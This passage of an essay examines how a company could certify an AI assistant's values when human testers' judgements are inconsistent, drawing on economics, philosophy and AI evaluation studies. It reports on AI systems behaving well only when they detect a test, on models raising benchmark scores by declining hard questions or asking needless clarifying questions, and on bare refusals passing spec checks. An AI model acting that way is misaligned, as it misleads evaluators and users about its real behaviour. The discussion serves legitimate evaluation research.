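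The company could instead ask its testers for reasons. Ruth might say that she values candour and Karim that he values kindness. These answers would settle the matter if they were accurate, but they are also behaviour, and an observer needs a reason to trust them more than the verdicts. People often don't know what influenced a judgement, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

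They illustrate the alternatives with a poker hand. Alice holds cards that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is playing very confidently. She calls, meaning she matches his bet and the better hand wins the money. Perhaps she wants the money and judged from the cards that she would win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants him to win, and judged from his confidence that he would. Either explanation fits her call. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she had estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, if the names in the code meant what they seemed to. With a human Alice, one could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards.

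That last method relies on a trusted choice, made in conditions where the observer expects no mistake. The company could use verdicts that its testers reach slowly, after discussion. If the company is right to assume that these conditions remove Ruth's wince, she would pick A over B, and that one verdict would distinguish her from Karim. To correct the rest of the form, the company must also assume that Ruth makes the same kind of error on the other messages.

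These assumptions are often reasonable, and if a company states them, other people can challenge them. But the third step is right about verdicts on their own, because any correction depends on an assumption that more verdicts of the same kind can't confirm.

### True preferences beneath the errors

Anyone who calls Ruth's wince an error assumes that she has an underlying preference. Many economists assume the same about consumers. In an approach called preference purification, they try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, and use those choices to judge what is good for them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudges" towards better decisions, describe the ideal chooser as someone with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A company could do the same by replacing each verdict with the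 one its tester would have given under those conditions.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no support for such an agent. They accept that people make mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for the same electricity, where price determines which tariff is better. Other inconsistencies have no such standard. In one experiment, students who already had a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. Losses feel larger than gains, which explains the gap but doesn't show which price is right.

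Their main argument concerns Joe, an ordinary man who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but flawless memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do. If that knowledge doesn't settle how to weigh pleasure against health, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices would then vary with the display just as Joe's do. Thoma (2020) considers the critique powerful.

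An alignment tester with perfect attention could still prefer reply A when they see both replies and reply B when they see each alone. Purification can correct for a misread message, but if the tester's values are unsettled, there may be no underlying preference to recover.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended purification, though Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’*, a later reply to him, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. A defender can also avoid the inner agent by defining purified preferences as those that result from the smallest change that would make a person's actual preferences consistent. This works when one change is clearly smaller than the others. But the tester who prefers A to B on Monday, and on Tuesday prefers a slightly less candid version of B to A, can restore consistency by dropping either preference,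 and neither change is obviously smaller.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest practice, which they call regularisation. A doctor who must treat an unconscious patient may adjust the patient's inconsistent survey answers to fit a usable model, without claiming to have found the patient's hidden preferences. The company could do the same for a tester who gives candour twice the weight of kindness when choosing and half the weight when rating. It might settle on equal weights. Replies A and B would then tie, but the company would only be deciding how to proceed, without claiming that the tester thought them equally good.

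### Values after reflection

Reflection might supply an answer that a tester doesn't yet have. The philosopher John Rawls described a method called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements of particular cases until they fit together. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious method, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would try to predict what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned better and were more like the people they wish to be, and would act on that prediction.

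Both ideas explain how a tester's present verdicts could be wrong by the tester's own standards. They also allow a considered change of mind to count as progress. But reflection doesn't have to lead everyone, or even one person on two occasions, to the same conclusion.

Infante and colleagues make this objection with a case from the statistician Leonard Savage. He considered two choices between gambles:

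- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing
- an 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2.5 million

Like many people, Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. These preferences violate his own theory of rational choice. He imagined a lottery with 100 tickets and saw that, in both choices, the options had different payouts only if one of the same 11 tickets was drawn. He then asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error.

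Savage's theory required him to change one preference, but it didn't determine which. He chose by considering a third question that he felt more confident about. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment on the same problem in which some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Their new answers may depend partly on which argument they heard.

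A tester's reflection could depend on its starting point in the same way. Suppose they begin with a doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient's feelings, conclude that a point of candour is worth two of kindness, and then choose reply A. If they had begun with a guest who criticises a grieving widow at a funeral, they might have decided that a point of candour is worth only 0.8 points of kindness and chosen reply B. They could reach a consistent set of principles from either start without making a mistake.

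Yudkowsky partly anticipated this problem by proposing to give most influence to extrapolated wishes that many people share, and less to those the AI cannot predict with confidence. That would avoid forcing an answer when people would reach different conclusions on reflection, but the wedding case may be one such case. Predicting the outcome of reflection that never took place also requires assumptions about how people ought to reflect. Armstrong and Mindermann describe existing proposals of this kind, including reflective equilibrium, as "underdefined and disputed".

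### Endorsement as the standard

Another response is to deny that a person's values could differ entirely from what people would endorse. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human values. An AI might predict those values well, but people would still have to confirm them, especially in new situations and as values change.

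A reader of their post objected that this is convenient for easy questions but breaks down on hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts, and they may reject their own answers on reflection or even prefer the judgement of some non-human process to their own. The reader argued that such cases would be paradoxes if people were always accurate about their values.

In reply, Bridgers accepts in *Human AI complementarity* that human values can be hard to elicit. She defends the narrower claim that an action isn't in line with human values if no human would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging it. Those conditions could include expert judgement, deliberation and AI help with spotting bias. For example, people could answer questions about how an AI should behave, and the AI could turn their answers into a draft constitution. People could then criticise the draft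 while the AI pointed out inconsistencies in their criticisms.

The narrower claim is easier to defend because a tester can make mistakes under ordinary conditions. It also supplies the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing, since it defines endorsement under good conditions as evidence of value. But it gives only a necessary condition, so if some people endorse reply A after careful discussion and others endorse B, both replies pass. Someone also still has to decide what makes conditions good. Discussion might help Ruth notice her wince, or it might give her better arguments for rejecting blunt replies.

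Prediction wouldn't settle this question, even if AI became good enough at predicting people to reduce the need for their input, as the reader also expected. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even if the observer knows what a person would do in every situation. An AI that could perfectly predict a committee's verdict would still need a reason to treat that verdict as right.

### A limit that self-knowledge would not remove

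A tester who knew their own values perfectly would still face another limit, because a test must support a claim about how the system will behave elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro's proof about systems that can respond to signs of a test compares a disposition to behave well everywhere with one that leads to the same behaviour during the test but different behaviour outside it. Both produce the same test results with the same probabilities, so no method that relies only on those results can tell them apart.

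The proof is short because it assumes that such a pair of dispositions exists, which is plausible if the system can detect a test. If it could not, the company could draw cases at random from real use and estimate the failure rate by ordinary statistics. Santos-Grueiro also proves that the average difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in real use is limited by how well the available signs distinguish the two. Making tests harder to recognise therefore reduces the problem, but adding more cases of the same recognisable kind does not.

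The proof does not depend on how the tester reaches a verdict. If Ruth replaced her wince with a written function that scored every reply exactly as her values require, both dispositions would still earn the same scores on the test. She would know exactly what she wanted from the assistant but could not tell from those scores whether she would get it outside the test.

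## Certificates that hold when values are unsettled

A company that can't recover its testers' values from their verdicts can still make claims that don't require knowing those values. It could claim only what holds however it asks the question, or report that some replies have no settled verdict. It could also name the people whose verdicts it counted, or test the assistant against a written document. These certificates are all weaker than "gives sound advice on family conflicts", and each has its own drawbacks.

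### Claims that every method of asking supports

Economists usually judge whether a change makes someone better off by what that person would choose. This works badly when the choice depends on the order of the options or on when the person is asked. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) keep only the choices that don't conflict. In their terms, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available, under any of the conditions the economist considers. Unlike preference purification, this approach makes no claim about true preferences behind the choices.

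Suppose the company asks a tester about four replies to the woman whose brother owes her money. Replies A, B and C are the candid, kind and brutally frank ones. Reply E is muddled, with 4 points for candour and 5 for kindness. The company asks in three ways. The tester weights candour and kindness at 2 to 1 when choosing side by side, 4 to 3 after talking to a colleague, and 1 to 2 when rating replies separately. The company treats the higher-rated reply as the chosen one.

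| | A (9, 3) | B (6, 6) | C (10, 0) | E (4, 5) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 21 | 18 | 20 | 13 | A, C, B, E |
| After discussion | 45 | 42 | 40 | 31 | A, B, C, E |
| Rated separately | 15 | 18 | 10 | 14 | B, A, E, C |

Every method puts A above C, A above E, and B above E. The methods disagree about the other three pairs (A and B, B and C, C and E), so those stay undecided. Bernheim and Rangel prove that when each method produces a complete ranking and can be used on any set of options, one option is unambiguously chosen over another exactly when every ranking puts it higher. The three rankings could equally come from one undecided tester whose commitments leave all three open, as in Levi's account of unresolved conflict.

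The company can now certify something like this: "For each of these 200 messages, none of the alternatives we tried beat the assistant's reply by every method of asking." Replies A and B to the woman meet this standard, and C and E don't. So the certificate rules out two of the four replies even though the tester hasn't decided how to weigh candour against kindness. However, the company has to choose the alternatives fairly, because even a bad reply would pass if all the alternatives were worse.

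Unambiguous choices can't form a cycle, even if the person's choices between pairs do. For example, the tester prefers A to B on Monday and a slightly less candid version of B to A on Tuesday. They also prefer B to the less candid version, which completes the cycle. When the company offers all three replies together, the tester has to pick one. If they pick A while the less candid version is available, their preference for that version over A is no longer unambiguous. Picking either of the other replies would break the cycle at a different point. The company therefore needs choices from larger sets as well as from pairs.

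Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other standard can settle more comparisons without overruling a choice. Ranking A above B when the tester once chose B while A was available means treating that choice as a mistake. A company that wants to claim more than the table supports has to decide which of the tester's answers to disregard.

The drawback is that adding a method can reduce the number of decided pairs but never increase it. With the first two methods alone, five of the six pairs in the table are decided. Adding separate ratings reduces this to three. When the company compared its new and old assistants by choice and by rating, the two methods gave the same result for 120 messages and left 80 undecided. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their standard may be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict severely.

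The word "never" also makes the standard sensitive to slips. If a tester misreports a firm preference 5% of the time and answers the same question ten times, there is a 40% chance of at least one slip, which would make the pair look undecided. The company would first have to remove random error, for example by taking the majority of repeated answers under each method.

Leaving out some of the answers could make the standard more decisive. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Stepping out in front of a car in this way shouldn't be taken as evidence that they prefer to be hit. But Bernheim and Rangel see no good reason to let the person settle a conflict between their choices by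 choosing which ones to trust, because that is just another choice made under its own conditions.

Leaving out misunderstood options would not help with Ruth, who winces at blunt replies however the company asks. Her answers all favor soft replies, so those replies would pass under this certificate even though they are wrong by her own values.

### Reporting what the verdicts leave undetermined

A form that offers only "acceptable" and "unacceptable" hides a tester's unsettled values, because a tester who thinks either answer would be reasonable still has to choose one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) suggests either letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling them to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

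That catches cases in which testers notice they have no settled answer. It misses a tester who confidently approves a reply when comparing it with another but just as confidently rejects it when reading it alone. So the company should also mark a reply as undetermined if different ways of asking testers about it produce different verdicts.

Suppose the threshold is still 90%. The assistant passes if testers approve at least 90% of all replies, and fails if the approved and undetermined replies together make up less than 90%. Otherwise the test as a whole is undetermined.

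| | Approved | Rejected | Undetermined | Possible share acceptable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 184 | 4 | 12 | 92% to 98% | Pass |
| Second assistant | 160 | 8 | 32 | 80% to 96% | Undetermined |
| Third assistant | 150 | 30 | 20 | 75% to 85% | Fail |

The certificate for the first assistant would read "approved 92%, rejected 2%, undetermined 6%". The company must not drop the undetermined replies from the total, because the second assistant would then score 160 out of 168, or 95%, and pass.

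Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, measured how well models follow published rulebooks, including the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave. When a model declined to engage with a test question, the judge gave no verdict and the question didn't count towards the score, so a model could raise its score by avoiding difficult questions. On OpenAI's document, two Claude models declined 3.7% and 4.6% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 3.3%. Counting every declined question as a violation lowered the Claude models' scores by 2.1 and 2.9 points and GPT-4o's by 1.3, but didn't change the order of the models. Undetermined verdicts differ from declined questions, but the same calculation shows how much a score depends on leaving them out.

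Allowing a third result also creates new problems. A tired tester can tick "maybe" just to finish the form, and a company can pressure its testers to record rejections as "maybe". An assistant may also learn to send vague replies that testers can't clearly approve or reject. The company can limit these problems by setting a maximum undetermined share in advance, as it does with the pass mark. If it chooses 10%, the first assistant still passes, and the second has to improve or take a narrower test.

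### Naming the testers, the method and the date

The company could also keep an ordinary pass rate and attach the conditions that produced it: "In March, these ten testers read version 3 of the assistant's replies one at a time and approved 92% of them." This indexed certificate doesn't cover other people, other questions or the same people in May, so it stays true if the testers later change their minds.

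Rhodes and Singer come close to this form in their tests. They fix the questions and the exact versions of the judge and each model, and they keep every reply and the instructions given to the judge. Anyone can then have a different judge mark the same replies without running the models again.

They did this with two further judges from other companies. One model's overall score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.216 depending on the judge. GPT-4o's share of violations of the strictest rules in OpenAI's document was 35.0% with the main judge and 22.5% and 42.5% with the other two. A buyer would learn very little from a certificate that gave one of these figures without naming the judge.

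The models' ranking changed much less from judge to judge. The two additional judges ranked them identically, and their ranking differed from the main judge's only in swapping two models whose scores were 0.02 apart. So companies may be able to certify that one model is better than another more safely than they can certify that a model is good enough. But this result comes from a small group of models, some far apart in quality, and a judge biased against bluntness could still rank a candid assistant and a kind one in the wrong order.

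Indexing leaves most of the judgment to the buyer. A charity that wants to use the assistant has to decide whether the ten testers resemble the people it helps, whether reading replies one at a time resembles real use, and whether a test from March still applies to the current version. If the company publishes only the number of testers and the date, the charity can't answer the first question. It would need to know how the company recruited the testers and how much they disagreed, and ideally see some of the replies they disagreed about.

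### Testing against a document

A company can avoid the question of anyone's values by certifying that the assistant follows a written standard. The claim would be, "On these 200 cases, this judge found that 96% of the replies complied with version 2 of our advice policy." *Reflect* (2026), which studies a method for making models follow written principles, takes this approach. It uses lists of ten and twelve principles with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and states that its evaluation measures conformity to the principles rather than general human preference.

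People who reject a standard can still agree about whether a system meets it. Outsiders can also check developers' systems against the developers' own documents. Rhodes and Singer found that GPT-4o violated OpenAI's strictest rules in 36.2% of the relevant tests. GPT-4o is sixteen months older than the version of the document they used, so they also tested GPT-5.5, which is newer than that version. On a matched set of strict rules, the violation rate was 31.7% for GPT-5.5 and 41.5% for GPT-4o.

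But much of a rulebook can't be tested this way. Rhodes and Singer extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents and asked three AI judges whether an assistant could obey or break each one in a single reply or action. A majority said yes for only 489. The share was 68.0% for the AI companies' documents but 25.4% for financial conduct rules, because regulations mostly bind firms. For example, the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, which is a duty about design rather than any one reply. The researchers excluded another 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. They also found that extraction tended to strip rules of their qualifications, which makes violations look more common than they are.

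The company's advice policy might say "Do not urge a user to cut off a relative unless the user describes danger." A judge could check most replies against that. But if the policy says "Be honest and kind", the judge has to rely on the values that the company tried to leave out to choose between reply A and reply B.

### How much the document leaves to the judge

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often a list of principles settles the choice between two replies. They took 21 principles from a public exercise in writing rules for an AI, and used GPT-4o to decide which reply better followed each one. The principles settle the choice only when they are in consensus, which means at least one favours a reply and none favours the other. The judge still has to decide if the principles conflict, with some favouring each reply, or if they are indifferent,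 with none favouring either.

Across two datasets of human preferences about safety, the principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. The rest were divided between consensus and indifference. Buyl and colleagues point out that a company can't easily fix this by rewriting its principles. Adding principles leaves fewer cases uncovered but creates more conflicts, and removing or narrowing controversial ones does the reverse.

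Even when the principles were in consensus, human annotators preferred the reply that the principles opposed in 28.9% of cases in one dataset. In the second dataset, they did so in 14.4% of cases for general preferences, 14.0% for safety and 20.0% for helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call these departures arbitrary, which is too strong. The annotators hadn't been working from this list of principles, so some may have cared about something it omits. GPT-4o, whose judgements defined the consensus, may also have misapplied the principles. As expected, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, whereas DeepSeek-V3 did so in 15.6% of cases in the first dataset.

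A more direct test is whether judges who read the same document reach the same verdict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. They gave the requests to twelve models and scored how strongly each reply favoured each value. The replies diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

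Three AI judges then read OpenAI's published document and marked 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. One judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, found problems with 48.1% of the replies, and the other two found problems with about 36% each. Pairs of judges agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of the replies. Agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42.

The disagreements often concerned what the document meant. In one case, the judges disagreed about whether an omission can violate the document's accuracy requirement. A parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 rated the reply compliant because nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it non-compliant because leaving out two well-established theories made it less accurate.

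Some requests may have had no compliant answer. The majority of judges found fault with all five of OpenAI's models in 0.7% of scenarios where the models gave similar replies, and in 9.7% of those where the replies differed most. Zhang and colleagues take such cases as a sign that the document contradicts itself, and give examples in which "assume best intentions" conflicts with the safety rules. All five models could also have handled a hard request badly. The count also treats "ambiguous" as a failure.

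These rates come from requests designed to create conflicts, so they don't show how often the document fails in ordinary use. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used real conversations. They adapted 56 rules from the principles Anthropic had published for Claude and asked five AI judges whether replies complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, including one that requires a reply to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the figure was above 85%. Unanimity among five judges is a demanding test, and the judges were fairly small open models, but the conversations weren't chosen for difficulty.

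He and colleagues told the judges how to read the rules, trying twelve strategies based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. Most of the strategies reduced disagreement over the five most disputed rules. A company could therefore include a method of interpretation in its certificate. A narrow reading and a broad one can give opposite verdicts on the same reply, so choosing between them is partly a decision about values, but the company would at least make that decision once and in public instead of leaving each judge to make it silently.

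Complying with the document can also be too easy. When someone in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, all of OpenAI's models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect themselves, while others offered no alternative. Zhang and colleagues report that the judges passed all of these replies, because the document doesn't distinguish a bare refusal from a useful one.

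### Credit for recognising a conflict

If neither the testers nor the document can settle the wedding case, the company could test whether the assistant notices the difficulty. Bao and colleagues propose giving credit for noticing. They object that most tests score one finished reply, so a model that asks a necessary question can look less helpful than one that guesses confidently.

In one of their examples, a user wants an email announcing the date when a dashboard will "go live". The timeline gives separate dates for the end of testing, technical access and the public launch. The assistant should ask which date the user means or leave a placeholder. In another, a company must choose one default level of assertiveness for an AI email assistant, but some customers want bold suggestions and others fear embarrassment. The assistant advising the company should explain the trade-off and recommend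 a default with safeguards, without pretending that everyone can have what they want.

For the woman's message, the corresponding certificate might be "The assistant identified the conflict between candour and kindness, or asked about a missing fact that mattered, in 34 of 40 difficult cases." The assistant could ask, for example, whether she has ever told her brother that she wants the money back. Testers who disagree about reply A and reply B could still agree that this question is useful.

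The proposal moves some of the judgement to an earlier stage, where someone has to decide which messages contain a real conflict and what a good response would be. In Bao and colleagues' pilot, five doctoral researchers outlined the cases, language models turned the outlines into prompts, and one of two AI judges marked each response against a description of the expected process. Like any written standard, that description leaves room for interpretation. Each response got only one verdict, although the researchers reviewed the judges' reasoning.

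An assistant could also earn credit just by asking a question every time. Bao and colleagues recognise this danger and want clarification to reduce risk without becoming an obstacle. The company could test for it by including messages that need no clarification and counting unnecessary questions as failures. It should also continue the conversation after the woman answers, since a good question followed by bad advice doesn't help her.

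### Whether the certificates cover the cases that matter

The obvious complaint is that all these certificates are strongest where nobody needed them. Most testers will approve a reply that is both candid and kind, however the company asks them, and a written policy will usually allow it. People want to know what the assistant will do when an honest reply would hurt someone, but in those cases the company reports "undetermined", names a panel, or cites a clause that its judges interpret differently. A buyer may see the word "certified" and never check how many cases were undetermined.

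This is a good reason to report difficult cases separately, as Bao and colleagues also want, but the weaker claims can do more than it suggests. A ranked above C under every method of asking, even though the message was a hard one. Many of the failures people fear most, such as urging someone to confront a violent relative, would rank below some alternative on any ranking a reasonable tester might hold. The certificates can cover those failures if the company includes enough relevant cases, though they can't cover the choice between A and B. If the tester's values are unsettled, a certificate that did cover that choice would be stating an answer the tester doesn't have.

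Another response is that society already relies on inconsistent judges. Two examiners can give the same essay different marks, doctors can disagree about whether a trainee is ready to practise, and courts reach split decisions. Universities, medical boards and courts still issue degrees, licences and judgments, and few people think they should wait until every judge agrees.

The comparison supports modest certificates better than ambitious ones. A degree names the university, the subject and the year, so it is indexed. Examiners can send a doubtful script to a second marker, and a medical board can withdraw a licence if a doctor later proves dangerous. The public relies on these procedures as well as on the original verdict. A company that wants similar trust would have to hear challenges to verdicts, collect complaints after release, and withdraw a certificate when either shows it was wrong.

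Courts have the most developed methods for handling disagreement about written rules. He et al. describe how judges follow earlier decisions, higher law overrides lower law, appeal courts review interpretations, and courts can strike down laws too vague to guide anyone. They argue that methods for training AI on written principles largely lack equivalents. The company could borrow some of these practices by publishing its verdict on the brother's wedding with reasons, applying it to similar messages, and letting an independent panel hear objections. That would make later verdicts more predictable, but a bad precedent would carry its error into them.

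But a court has an authority that a tester lacks. When the highest court rules on a debt, its decision settles what the parties legally owe, even if other judges would have ruled differently. A tester's approval of reply A doesn't make it good advice for the woman. The legal comparison therefore justifies claiming that the company followed a fair procedure, but not that the assistant shares anyone's values.

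A model's mistakes can also spread faster than a court's. Buyl and colleagues point out that legal precedents develop one case at a time, which leaves room for review and correction, whereas a model can repeat the same judgement across millions of conversations as soon as a developer releases it. A lenient examiner affects only the students whose papers they mark, but if the company settles the wedding case badly, everyone who writes in with a similar quarrel gets the same bad advice.

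A judge usually has to decide the case, but the company can restrict what it certifies the assistant to do. It could let the assistant answer freely on the kinds of message where the verdicts agree and, for the rest, have it set out both considerations or refer the user to a person. The woman would then have to weigh candour against kindness herself, which may be less help than she wanted.
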